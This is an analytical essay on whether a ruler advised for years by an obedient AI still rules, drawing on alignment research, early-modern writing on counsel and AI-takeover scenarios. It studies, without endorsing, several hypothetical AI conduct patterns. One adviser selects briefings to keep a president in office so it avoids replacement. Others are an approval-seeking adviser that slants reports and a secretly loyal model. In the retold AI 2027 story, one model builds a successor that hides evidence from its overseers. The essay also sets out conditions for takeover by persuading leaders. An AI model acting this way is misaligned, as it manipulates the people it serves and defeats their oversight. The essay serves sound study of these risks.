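# Rulers whose values are reshaped by the AI systems serving them

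## How an obedient AI adviser can change what a ruler wants

A ruler who governs with the help of an AI system gives it orders and also learns from it what is happening in the country and what she might do about it. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, has dealt mostly with the orders. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that its methods usually treat a person's wants as fixed, although wants change over time and an AI system can change them. If a system obeys every order for years while its advice alters what the ruler wants, her later orders will reflect its influence. The system will carry them out as faithfully as it did the earlier ones, but it is unclear whether she or the system is then ruling.

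A ruler here is a person or small group with decisive political power, which in some scenarios is the head of an AI company. Rulers have begun to ask AI systems questions. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) relays reports that President Donald Trump asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans might react to the capture of their president, though no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the later operation.

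A hypothetical president takes office intending to leave after two terms. After six years of briefings from an AI system that obeys her in everything, she wants to stay.

### Wants, values and obedience

The president is the system's principal, meaning that it acts on her behalf and follows her instructions. The system is also her adviser because it gives her information and advice.

A ruler's beliefs are what she takes to be true, for instance that unrest is rising in the provinces. Her preferences are what she would choose from a set of options at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing against another, which distinguishes it from a matter of fact. An official can check the belief about unrest by visiting the provinces, but the visit wouldn't settle whether she prefers staying to leaving.

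Values are the standards by which a person forms preferences and judges outcomes, and they last longer than preferences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes values from shallow preferences that operate only in particular instances. A president who favours one tax plan in May and another in June has changed a preference, but if she stops believing that power should change hands regularly, she has changed a value. Preference shaping is the general term for changing what a person wants, whether or not anyone intends the change. Value drift is a gradual change in a person's values over months or years.

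An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal wants. A system that misunderstands a president and books the wrong hall for her speech still qualifies, because it was trying to do what she wanted. The definition does not consider where her wants came from, so a system that tries on every day of her presidency to do what she wants that day can qualify even if its own briefings produced the want.

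A corrigible system lets its principal correct it, retrain it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) applied the term to a system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite a rational agent's default incentives to resist. More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, described corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through designated channels. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds a condition that matters a great deal for a ruler: the system must follow a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Without that condition, a system could leave its off switch accessible and accept every correction, yet influence people so that nobody wants to correct it. Soares et al. addressed a narrow form of this problem when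 they looked for ways to remove a system's incentive to cause or prevent the pressing of its own shutdown button. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which influence is inappropriate, which leads to the disputed notion of manipulation, roughly influence that bypasses or undermines a person's capacity to reason.

### Misinformed, or changed?

A bad adviser can give a ruler a false picture of the world without changing her goals, or it can change the goals themselves. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead him to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it holds endangered species. Or he might know the facts but, under pressure he does not notice, come to believe that economic needs should override the forest. They also describe a third failure, in which he knows the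 facts and keeps his values but has the assistant write his public comment, which misstates his position.

Philosophers separate facts from goals by distinguishing derived preferences from fundamental ones. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, imagine someone choosing between two lottery tickets. He is indifferent until he learns that the left-hand ticket has won, and then he wants that one. This new preference derives from what he learned and his existing desire to win. A fundamental preference doesn't derive from any other preference, so when it changes, the person's goals have changed.

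Some economists have held that people's fundamental preferences never change, only their information. If they were right, the only question in the president's case would be whether the information was good or bad. Strohmaier and Messerli reject that view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons to reject it: habit and social imitation explain a good deal of changed behaviour, appetites shift with age and hormones, and ideas such as self-restraint make little sense unless a person's motives can change. A child who outgrows a game, for example, seems to have changed more than her beliefs about it.

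In a particular case, though, the two kinds of change can look the same. Decision theory, in one standard version, has a person multiply how much she wants each outcome by how probable she thinks it, and choose the act with the highest total. The president's choice fits that form, with invented numbers. Leaving office counts as 0. Staying is worth +20 to her if a crisis comes that only she could manage, and −10 if none comes, because she would then have outstayed her term for nothing. On taking office she puts the chance of such a crisis at 20%:

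0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4

So she means to leave. Now let six years of briefings raise her estimate to 40%:

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = +2

She wants to stay, though she cares about exactly what she cared about before. Alternatively, let her estimate remain at 20% while she comes to mind outstaying her term much less, at −2.5 instead of −10:

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−2.5) = +2

A president with an inflated estimate of the chance and one who had stopped minding would make the same decision equally strongly. But if the true chance was 20% all along, only the first would go back to her old plan on learning it.

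Correcting the facts and watching what she does therefore looks like a good test, but it requires someone who knows the facts independently of the adviser and a way to interpret her reaction, which is difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a set of goals plus a "planner", which is everything that turns goals into conduct, including biases and mistakes. They prove that any goals are compatible with any conduct, given a suitable planner. To prove this, they choose a planner that produces the observed conduct whatever the goals are. They argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such contrived ones, because some of them are among the simplest available, and every sensible reading of a person has a rival of about equal simplicity with the goals reversed. More observation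 would not help, since they already assume the observer knows perfectly how the person behaves.

This result is less of a problem for people who know the president. Armstrong and Mindermann note that humans often agree on when someone is being irrational, so people must share assumptions that conduct alone does not supply. An old friend has those assumptions, but a system that learns only from the president's decisions or approval may not. Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods of learning what people want pick up biases, moods and beliefs along with preferences. They think a mere change of belief should generally not count as a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two in practice.

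The obvious remedy is to ask her, which helps somewhat, but she may keep citing the danger of a crisis out of habit long after it stopped being her reason. False beliefs and changed values also reinforce each other over time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect the distortion. A president who spends six years responding to alarming reports will have promoted the officials who took them seriously, and she will hear from those officials every day. If she gets a correct report in the sixth year, she may no longer judge it by the standards she had in the first.

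### How the influence travels

Direct advice is the most obvious way an AI adviser can change what a ruler wants. The president asks whether to announce that she will not run again, and the adviser recommends waiting until the budget has passed, because a departing president loses leverage. The advice is sound, and so is the advice to wait again the following spring, for a different reason. By the fifth postponement, she has begun to plan as though she might stay, though she never decided to.

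Ordinary users already rely on AI advice in ways that would matter more if the user were a ruler. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's Claude models. They found users who asked permission for basic decisions, and replies that labelled other people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about them without directing users back to their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a chat transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterwards. The researchers did find users who had acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and users who regretted sending messages it had written. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment, but they do not treat this as evidence that none occurred.

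Argument over many conversations works more slowly, and it can change a preference without supplying new facts. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a reader who prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe. Once he realises this, he may come to prefer Melville to Goethe for the sake of consistency. Suppose the president would rather finish her school reform than keep her party united, and would rather keep her party united than retire on schedule. Over a winter of evening talks, the adviser persuades her that she should therefore prefer finishing the reform to retiring on schedule. The reasoning is valid, but she could also have been consistent by changing one of her original rankings, for example by deciding that retiring on schedule mattered more than party unity. The adviser influenced her conclusion by pressing her on one ranking and leaving the others alone.

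The adviser also chooses what the ruler reads. Several thousand cables, polls and reports arrive each day, and the adviser passes on thirty. Even if all thirty are true, a selection that leans towards unrest in the provinces and blunders by her likely successor will lead her to conclude that the country cannot spare her. She can question the adviser's recommendations and arguments, but she cannot weigh a report she never saw. Her later satisfaction with the briefings is poor evidence that the selection was fair, because the briefings may have changed the values she judges them by. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this problem with a system that decides whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He currently wants the system never to show them, but if it does and he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he will want it always to show them.

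### Four versions of the president's adviser

The versions of this story differ in why the briefings were written as they were, but the public record of the president's sixth year is the same in all of them. She declares that she wants to stay in office and orders the adviser to draft the necessary legal changes, which it does. It would have written her farewell address just as readily if she had asked, and she can switch it off whenever she likes.

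In Version A the adviser gave her sound evidence and showed its reasons. She could check both, and she sometimes rejected its conclusions. Perhaps the country really had become more dangerous, or perhaps she had thought harder about term limits.

In Version B, the developers trained the adviser on the ruler's approval. Its only aim is to select reports she likes, and she happened to like reports in which she was indispensable. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well. Its training rewards her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up content with a diet that might have horrified her at the start. Approval can be a poor guide in real use too. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations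 with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions, although they acknowledge that this may reflect a robust human desire to defer.

In Version C, the adviser selected reports to get the ruler to stay in office because that served one of its own aims. For instance, it might have expected her successor to replace it. It was obedient in the sense that it refused nothing, but it had also arranged matters so that she would not order anything it had reason to refuse.

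In Version D, the company that made the adviser preferred this president to her rivals and trained the slant into the system. The adviser therefore needs no aim of its own, and the president does not know that anyone outside her government influenced the briefings. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns of a stronger form of this, in which AI systems have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.

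The president's orders would not reveal which adviser she has. The adviser in Version A has intent alignment and is corrigible under all of the definitions. The adviser in Version B accepts every correction, but whether it meets Carey and Everitt's condition depends on whether giving someone agreeable reports counts as inappropriate influence. The adviser in Version C lacks intent alignment, but none of her instructions ever exposes this. The adviser in Version D serves its maker on matters affected by the slant and the president on everything else.

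There are three main answers to who rules the president's country. One is that she still does. She gives the orders and can withdraw them, and every politician gets their values from somewhere, including from advisers. This answer is easiest to accept in Version A, though a defender can extend it to the other versions by arguing that the wish to stay is now hers.

Another answer is that the AI rules, without having used force, because the person in power has come to share its goals. Version C is the clearest case. An online essay, *slightly super persuasion will do*, suggests that an AI seeking power should be able to choose a human proxy or, more realistically, several.

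The remaining answer is that neither the president nor the system is wholly in control. In Version B, the president did not form her wish independently, and the system never had a wish about her tenure. Over six years, her ratings shaped the reports, which in turn shaped her, without anyone choosing the result.

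## The view that the ruler still rules

A president may change her mind after six years of advice, but people who think she still rules can argue that advisers have always influenced rulers in this way. Kings had tutors, confessors and chancellors, some of whom shaped a king's wishes from childhood. When a chancellor talked a king into a war, the decision was still the king's.

### Counsellors and kings

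The English statesman Francis Bacon, in *Of Counsel*, assured princes that relying on advice did not diminish them. He cited the myth in which Jupiter marries Metis, whose name means counsel, swallows her while she is pregnant, and then gives birth to Pallas from his own head. Bacon took this to mean that kings should let their counsellors work on a matter until it is ready to be decided, then take it back and issue the decision themselves. The president followed this pattern when she declared that she would stay and ordered the adviser to draft the legal changes. But Bacon also wanted the decision to look as though the king had thought of it, so a ruler's name on a decree is weak evidence that the idea was the ruler's.

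Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, offered a clearer test. Someone who commands gives no reason except his own will, while someone who counsels gives reasons drawn from the listener's own benefit. A subject may have a duty to obey a command but never to follow counsel, and a king who promised to follow counsel would turn it into a command. The president made no such promise, so by Hobbes's test she has received six years of counsel and no commands.

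Joanne Paul, in *Counsel and Command in Early Modern English Thought*, describes a "paradox of counsel" that occupied English writers from the end of the Wars of the Roses to the end of the Civil War. If a monarch must follow counsel, she is not fully sovereign, and if she may ignore it, counsel is futile. The president may ignore hers, so by this reasoning she is sovereign. But the advice she may ignore still has a large effect, because it changes what she wants.

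People have sometimes treated a persuaded king as unfit to rule. According to Paul, one position in the Civil War debates was that counsel should direct an incapacitated monarch, and that incapacity could include "seducement" by counsellors with private interests. Parliament would supply the counsel, which in effect made parliament sovereign. This is an exception to the claim that nobody regards a persuaded king as deposed, but it also helps the president's defenders, because whoever has the authority to declare that a ruler's wishes are not really hers can rule in her place, and her rivals can usually find an adviser to blame.

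### Who answers for the decision

If the president's decision to stay leads to bloodshed, someone has to answer for it. She can explain her reasons to a court or an electorate, but nobody can vote the AI adviser out or send it to prison. Thompson (2010), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, recalls that Chinese emperors reportedly had ministers mutilated when imperial decisions went wrong, and remarks that advisers to officials now have less to worry about. An AI adviser presumably has even less to worry about. Hobbes thought that whoever asks for counsel "is author of it" and cannot fairly punish the person who gave it. If influence excused rulers, every ruler with a persuasive adviser would have an excuse, and a ruler who expected trouble could acquire such an adviser.

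This is a good reason to hold the president responsible, but it doesn't show that she alone is in control. Olle Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that a person who intentionally creates the conditions for someone else's free act, and so causes it, can be fully to blame for it, though not necessarily the only one to blame. If he is right, the company in Version D, which trained a slant into the adviser, could be fully to blame for the president's decision without making her any less to blame. In Version B, the adviser only learned to select reports she liked, and nobody set out to change her mind. She may be the only person left to answer for the decision, but that would be because there is nobody else to hold responsible, which is weak evidence that she was in control.

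### Whether her new values can be wrong

A critic might say that staying in office is bad for the president herself. When she took office six years ago, she would have considered staying a betrayal of her country's constitution, but she would now consider leaving a desertion. If her own values are the only standard of what is good for her, the critic is favoring her earlier values over her current ones and has no further standard to justify that choice.

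People who believe in moral truths independent of anyone's wishes will reject the premise. Even if it is true, it gives her new values no higher standing than her old ones, and the argument shows at most that nobody can call her mistaken. That would be equally true if someone had changed her values by drugging her coffee, and few people would then say she was in control. So how her values changed must matter as well as what they are now, and theories of autonomy are attempts to identify which kinds of change leave a person in charge of herself.

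### An adviser that tries to do what she wants

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment as trying to do what one's principal wants, though he called the principal the operator. This definition fits the president's defence closely. It judges a system by its motives and leaves out its knowledge and skill, so an honest mistake does not count against the system. Christiano kept the definition narrow to separate the problem of a system's motives from other problems, such as working out which outcomes are good. He thought many of those were less urgent and would probably need different methods.

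Read literally, the definition concerns only what the operator wants at the time. To apply it to the president's adviser, an observer would ask each day what the president wants and whether the adviser is trying to do it. The adviser passes every day in Version A, where it gives her sound evidence and shows its reasons. It also passes every day in Version B, because each morning she wants the reports it selects. It could pass for more than two thousand days in a row while she went from wanting to leave to wanting to stay, because the observer never compares one day with another.

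Version C fails because the adviser chose reports to serve its own aim. Version D is harder to judge. If the adviser is trying to help the company that made it, it fails on every report that the slant affects. But the company might have trained it to believe, wrongly, that the country would collapse under anyone else. It could then be sincerely trying to serve the president, and under the definition the slant would count as an honest mistake. Christiano acknowledged that it is unclear how to apply words such as "intention" to an AI system. He also warned against assuming that a system is trying to achieve whatever objective its developers trained it on.

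He did not mean the definition so literally. When asked about it, he explained that by "want" he meant an idealised notion that is hard to define, and that people can have preferences about how their own values develop. On her first day in office, for example, the president might have preferred that no adviser talk her out of her belief in term limits. If the test counts that preference, the adviser might have failed it long before the sixth year, even in Version B. So "what she wants" has to mean what she wants now for the definition to support the claim that she still rules.

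### How writers on coups classify such a regime

Research on how people might use AI to seize power usually counts a regime as human if humans choose the goals of its AI systems. Forethought sorts the dangers largely by whom the systems serve. An AI workforce might be openly loyal to a head of state, or secretly loyal to someone else, most likely an executive at an AI company. Either way, the people the systems serve hold the power. According to Forethought's report, a coup leader who replaced even close allies with loyal AI systems could act "entirely according to their own will". The president's case raises the question of where that will came from. This question matters less to Forethought because it is studying how a coup could succeed.

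Forethought considers coups in which the plotters unknowingly rely on AI systems with hidden aims of their own. It suggests that these coups might succeed temporarily, until the systems seized power themselves. On that account, human rule ends at the seizure. In Version C there may never be a seizure, because the adviser achieves its aims while the president remains in office. An observer waiting for one would classify her regime as human indefinitely.

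*Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar distinction. It describes the risk that a few people who choose the goals of very capable AI systems could end up making all of society's important decisions. By this standard Version D is a human regime, but the humans who chose the slant work for the company, so it is a poor example for showing that the president rules. The article also acknowledges that there is no clean distinction between human and AI power, and that many scenarios involve some of both. It concentrates on human power partly because some of the dynamics are specific to human actors. That is a sensible way to limit the subject, but it gives little support to the view that a ruler with altered values is in control.

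### The power to dismiss the adviser

The president can switch off the adviser whenever she likes, and this is probably the best evidence that she is in charge. But she will do it only if she wants to, and the adviser has had six years to influence whether she wants to. In Version C it could have done this without lying, by leaving out the few reports that would have made her suspicious and praising her judgment in relying on it.

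Her defenders can reply that the same is true of a trusted human minister. Suppose she had relied for six years on a chief of staff who decided whom she met and which papers reached her desk. She would be reluctant to dismiss him, partly because her idea of a good chief of staff came from him. People would still say that she was the president and could dismiss him. If depending on an adviser were enough to remove a ruler's power to dismiss him, many rulers in history would not count as having ruled.

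This reply is strong, but older writers on counsel were more wary of trusted ministers than it suggests. In *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli wrote that an unwise prince might be governed well if he handed his affairs to one very prudent man, but he expected such a man to soon take the state from him. Bacon thought that princes had lost power to their counsellors only when one grew too great or several combined too closely, and that rulers soon discovered and cured both problems. England under Elizabeth I developed strong councils and, according to Liberty Fund (2024), a deep suspicion of overly powerful counsellors. So these precedents support the president's defenders only if the checks on human counsellors also work on an AI adviser.

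An AI adviser has much more access to the president than a minister would. A minister sleeps, travels and has a department to run, whereas an AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American worker in Forethought's figures. The longer hours leave the president less time to think about her future without the adviser, though they don't by themselves make it more persuasive. Bacon wanted counsellors to know their master's business better than his nature, because a counsellor who studied the king's nature would be tempted to feed his moods. After six years of daily conversation, the AI adviser may know a great deal about both the president's business and her nature.

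A single AI system can also serve every office of government, whereas a minister runs only one. Forethought points out that an entire AI workforce could consist of copies of one system. If the president doubts a briefing and checks it with the defence ministry, the treasury and her party's pollsters, she may get the same slant from all of them. 80,000 Hours imagines a company called Apex AI that supplies the advisers and data analysis for the council overseeing American AI development. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, economic models produced for the council predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The scenario is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it shows how a president could lose a decision without anyone disobeying her. She would also find it hard to dismiss a system used this widely. A ministry can carry on after its minister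 goes, but switching off a system that every ministry depends on might halt the government.

The AI adviser may also have no rivals. Hobbes advised rulers to hear their counsellors separately, so that they could interrupt and question each one. Bacon thought the best remedy for self-interested advice was for princes to know their counsellors as well as their counsellors knew them, but he also expected counsellors to keep watch on one another. A deputy who wanted the chief minister's job had a reason to collect evidence against him and a chance to show it to the king. If AI systems have replaced the deputies, there may be nobody left with both the access to tell the president that her briefings lean one way and something to gain from telling her.

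None of these differences is inevitable. The president could keep human advisers who disagree with one another, or limit the system to one office. In some respects an AI adviser should be easier to remove than a minister, because it has no followers in parliament or friends in the army. Auditors could also have it prepare thousands of invented briefings and check them for a slant, which no minister would tolerate. The president's power to dismiss it is most useful when she regularly hears from people who do not depend on it for their information. In Version A she could check its evidence and sometimes rejected its conclusions, so she was able to discover a bad adviser and was used to disagreeing with it. In Version C she might need to hear from an official who had read the reports that the adviser left out.

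## The view that the AI rules: takeover by persuading people in power

In Version C, the adviser expected the president's successor to replace it, so it selected reports that would make the president want to stay in office, and she stayed. The adviser broke no law and refused no order. People who think that the AI now rules argue that if it had expected better treatment from her successor, it would have selected different reports, and she would probably have left after two terms. The outcome therefore depends on the adviser's aim, which it achieves by shaping what she wants. On this view, the AI system has taken over without force, gaining decisive power because people in power come to want what it wants.

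By the same test, the AI does not rule in Version A, because the president could check its evidence and her decisions would have changed much less if the AI had had a different aim. In Version D, the outcome depends on what the company wants, so the company has a better claim than the AI to be ruling.

### Where the idea comes from

Daniel Kokotajlo described an early version of the idea in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), a post about software that selects people's news, chats with them or coaches someone on how to win them over. He expected these tools to improve gradually, along with defences against them, and society to become somewhat worse at reasoning together. He was thinking mainly of followers of ideologies, who would use the tools on one another and on outsiders. In his subtitle he asked about "AI takeover without AGI or agency", where AGI means AI that can do most of what people can,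 but he later called that phrase a mistake. He also counted a takeover as happening once it becomes too late to reduce the danger, which may be before anyone loses office. For the president, that might be the day she stops wanting to look into how her briefings are written.

In the discussion that followed, one contributor imagined a very persuasive AI that talks a group of people into filling the world with paperclips. People would do the fighting, research and accounting, and it would look like one group of humans conquering the rest. The contributor still called this an AI takeover, because the humans would be doing the AI's bidding. He also applied the term to a case in which people use a persuasion tool on themselves as a joke and it works. That is harder to defend, because the tool has no aim that could determine the outcome.

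*slightly super persuasion will do* applies the idea to leaders, arguing that an AI would not need extraordinary powers because Lenin and Hitler took over countries with human ones. An AI could help several people to gain power and give more help to those who made progress. The post predicts that the heads of AI companies will be the first targets, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased towards what they helped to make. A persuaded company head would also be very useful to the AI, because the company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people.

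The post offers no evidence that any company head is unusually easy to persuade. Its evidence about persuasion in general comes from users whose conversations with chatbots led them into delusions and sometimes ruined their lives, and it concedes that these users are probably more mentally ill than average. These cases show that AI systems can change some people greatly, but a ruler has staff, rivals and a press corps watching for odd behaviour.

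### Five conditions

The adviser in Version C can take over only if it has a lasting aim of its own, access to the president and enough skill to persuade her. There must also be no rival source that can expose it, and the president must have enough power to matter.

The AI's aim has to last because values change slowly. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes broad goals, which cover long periods and large scales, from narrow ones, such as advising on a particular stock trade within the next minute. An AI adviser whose only goal is to write a good briefing today has no reason to influence who is president in three years. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop broad goals.

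The aim also has to survive upgrades, since a government would probably replace its AI system several times in six years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, treats this as a serious problem for the AI. In it, Agent-4 is supposed to build its successor, Agent-5, to follow the company's rules, but secretly builds it to make the world safe for Agent-4. Developers might stop the aim from being passed on if they could train each new system without relying on the old one.

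Access means that the president often consults the adviser on matters related to its aim. If she uses it only to translate letters, it has little opportunity to make her want another term. People have good reason to be wary of strangers who want something from them. That wariness should protect a ruler in a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, but it protects her less from a system that has been right about small things every day for six years.

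People disagree about how much skill the adviser needs. A reader of *slightly super persuasion will do* suggested that superhuman persuasion may arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution has already made humans good at persuasion, which helped our ancestors reproduce. Another reader pointed out that cult leaders have relied on drugs and power games as well as words. But Kastner, who wrote a scenario about a company head seizing power, tentatively thinks that the political skill of the best humans might be enough if the AI also had extremely good information about what everyone involved wanted and knew. An adviser that serves every ministry could have that information. Even so, getting a particular president to do a particular thing is different from shifting the average opinion of a million voters by a few points.

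A rival source could expose the adviser, but exposure is not always enough. In *AI 2027*, safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The committee in charge then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a Chinese company is only two months behind. A warning therefore works only if the people who could stop the system believe it and think they can act on it without losing too much. Competition might make them more willing to act. *AI 2027* has one dominant American company, but *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the same group, the AI Futures Project, has two strong rivals only a month behind the leader. A government that could get nearly the same service elsewhere would lose less by dropping a suspect adviser.

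Finally, the ruler must have enough power to deliver what the AI wants. *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that twentieth-century dictators did, since they could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed. A president who needs the consent of parliament, the courts and her own party can deliver much less, so the AI would have to persuade them too.

Invented numbers show how the conditions combine. If each has a 70% chance of holding, given that the previous ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An AI could improve its chances by working on ten rulers at once. Suppose access, secrecy and power vary independently from one ruler to the next, while the AI's aim and skill are the same throughout. The chance of succeeding with at least one ruler is then

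0.7² × (1 − (1 − 0.7³)¹⁰) ≈ 0.48

Adding more rulers would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 0.7², or 49%. The calculation also assumes that if one ruler discovers the scheme, the other nine learn nothing. If a single discovery would ruin all ten attempts, the chance that they all stay secret is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%. Working on many rulers therefore helps the AI only if they don't warn one another.

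### Two stories about persuaded leaders

After the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 finishes building Agent-5. Agent-5 works out from the company's emails and messages what evidence would make the committee stop the project, and ensures that none appears. It also supplies evidence that encourages the committee to trust it with more autonomy. By December 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly, and nearly everyone with access does so for hours a day. Agent-5 adjusts its advice to suit its aims and arranges favours between politicians. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it prefers to work through the existing political system.

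Most of these officials still want to beat China, as they did before Agent-5 existed, but they now wrongly believe that the system is safe. They are fairly easy to persuade because they had already decided that things were probably fine. The clearest change in what they want is their attachment to Agent-5. Losing it would feel like having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. An official who learned in the first week that it was unsafe might have shut it down at once, but by December he might look for reasons to wait. Apart from that attachment, the story illustrates takeover through false beliefs better than takeover through changed values, and learning the truth could still undo much of it.

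The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is about a human who uses AI to gain power. It assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, but that nobody can confidently check what goals a system has. In it, the CEO of OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. He talks to an unmonitored copy of Agent-3, which never refuses a request and keeps no logs, about secretly making the company's AI systems loyal to him. As they discuss the plan, he becomes more convinced that it could work. He eventually gives the order, and copies of Agent-3 retrain the systems.

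The rest of the plot is mostly persuasion. Agent-4, which is secretly loyal to the CEO, exaggerates the risks to talk ambitious members of the government's oversight committee out of seeking more power. Its successor, Agent-5, writes the CEO's speeches, promotes favourable stories about him on social media and quietly sabotages his rivals. A friend of his wins the presidency in 2028. The CEO grows more megalomaniacal and ends up governing through a president with no real power.

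Now suppose Agent-3 had wanted more freedom for itself and had steered those early conversations towards the plan. The CEO would still have told his employees that he was investigating spies, and they would have given him the access he needed. Agent-3 would still have prepared the training data, but it would have made the new systems loyal to Agent-3's aims. The CEO could not have told the difference, because nobody in the story can confidently check an AI system's goals. Agent-5 would have written the same speeches and helped the same friend into office. Even the CEO's private diary could have been the same, since in both versions talking to Agent-3 convinces him.

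The two versions would diverge if the CEO ordered something that conflicted with Agent-5's aims. A sufficiently persuasive Agent-5 could prevent this by making sure he never wanted to give such an order. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a takeover by the CEO and one in which the AI exploits him and later turns on him "look basically identical from the outside". The first version counts as human rule only because the story assumes that the AI systems have the goals he intended. Members of the project put the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator at 2% to 20% if there is no AI takeover. People living under such a dictator might be unable to tell whether an AI had taken over.

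Observers who say that the CEO rules and those who say that Agent-5 does are both guessing about Agent-5's goals.

### Whether anyone has lost power

The philosopher Bales argues that whether a takeover means someone has lost power depends on the kind of power involved. Gaining power to do things does not always leave others worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients become healthier. Power over people, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, can also be harmless, as when a basketball team lets a good coach decide how it trains. When power over someone is illegitimate, Bales calls it domination, and the person subject to it has been disempowered.

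In Version C, the adviser has power over the president, because it got her to stay when she would otherwise have left. Bales discusses a view on which such power is domination unless its holder uses it for the other person's benefit. The adviser used this power to avoid being replaced, so on this view it dominated her. On another view, there is no domination if she benefits, whatever the adviser's motive. She is happy in office and believes retirement would have made her miserable, but the adviser helped produce both the happiness and the belief. Bales favours the first, stricter view.

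He also describes two other kinds of disempowerment. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, which need not happen to the president or her citizens. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales defines this narrowly, so that even the whims of a single human dictator count as human influence. In a footnote, he says that it is not disenfranchisement when AI systems influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and prefer, though this raises similar issues.

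In Bales's terms, an AI could take over without force and dominate a ruler while humanity as a whole kept its influence. One reply is that the AI still rules, because influence that only passes through the president isn't hers, just as an interpreter doesn't decide what a treaty says. But unlike an interpreter, who knows the words are someone else's, the president regards the wish to stay as her own. Whether she is right is a question about autonomy, which we can't settle by counting who holds power.

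The claim that the AI rules is also more convincing if the adviser's aim is broad enough to affect most of the president's decisions. An adviser that wanted only to avoid replacement might leave taxes, schools and foreign policy entirely to her. It would then control who was president and little else, which is serious but falls short of ruling the country.

### Power is contested

*slightly super persuasion will do* began as an argument with a friend who believed there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, easy profits disappear because many traders are looking for them. Similarly, if there were an easy way to capture a country, ambitious people would already have tried it and others would have learned to resist. A hacker can take over a computer suddenly, but people in a country would notice strange events and push back.

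The post replies that determined people have nevertheless taken over countries. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could also wait. Its arrival might even cause the crisis it needed, for example through mass unemployment. The historical cases show that resistance sometimes fails, though the post admits that most people with such ambitions fail too. They also fit the president's case poorly, because Lenin and Hitler wanted power long before they had it. An AI that backed someone like them would be choosing a ruler whose wishes already suited it, and he might stop listening once he had won.

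Society can also resist without knowing that the adviser exists. When the president announces that she is staying past her term, judges, opposition parties and perhaps her own deputy will object, as they would with any president. This protects society well when the AI's aim requires something conspicuous, but poorly when it requires only renewing a contract or slightly loosening a safety rule.

Competition for power can also help the adviser. In *AI 2027*, some officials refuse to use Agent-5, and rivals who do use it outperform them. The president might have doubts about her adviser but keep it because the opposition leader has one.

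### Quicker ways to take over

A very capable AI might not need a president's help to take power. *slightly super persuasion will do* itself predicts "far quicker paths" to power than human proxies. A system that could run and defend its own factories would gain little from giving a president six years of carefully selected briefings.

Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of capability in which controlling people is worthwhile for an AI. A weaker system couldn't control them, and a stronger one would have little reason to, because it could do their work better than they can and would have little to fear from them. Persuading rulers makes most sense for an AI within the zone. But Bales notes that the zone may not exist, because any system able to control people might also be able to do without them.

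If the zone exists, its length depends partly on when AI systems can maintain themselves without human labour. In an interview reported by the newsletter Import AI (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra says this could happen within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10%. Even ten years is longer than the president has been in office. If Lee is right, an AI seeking power would probably depend for decades on people who run mines and power stations, so it would have a reason to influence whoever commands them.

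Persuasion might also be a first stage, used until the AI no longer needs humans. A reader of *slightly super persuasion will do* suggested that an AI that still needed humans would convince everyone it was safe, speed up the deployment of robots and then take over. In that case, the president would rule only while the AI still needed her signature.

Force is not always the better option for a strong system either. Bales points out that people would probably retaliate, using whatever AI systems they still controlled. Kastner's scenario originally included a military coup, but he dropped it after deciding that an AI capable of defeating the army could probably do something less heavy-handed.

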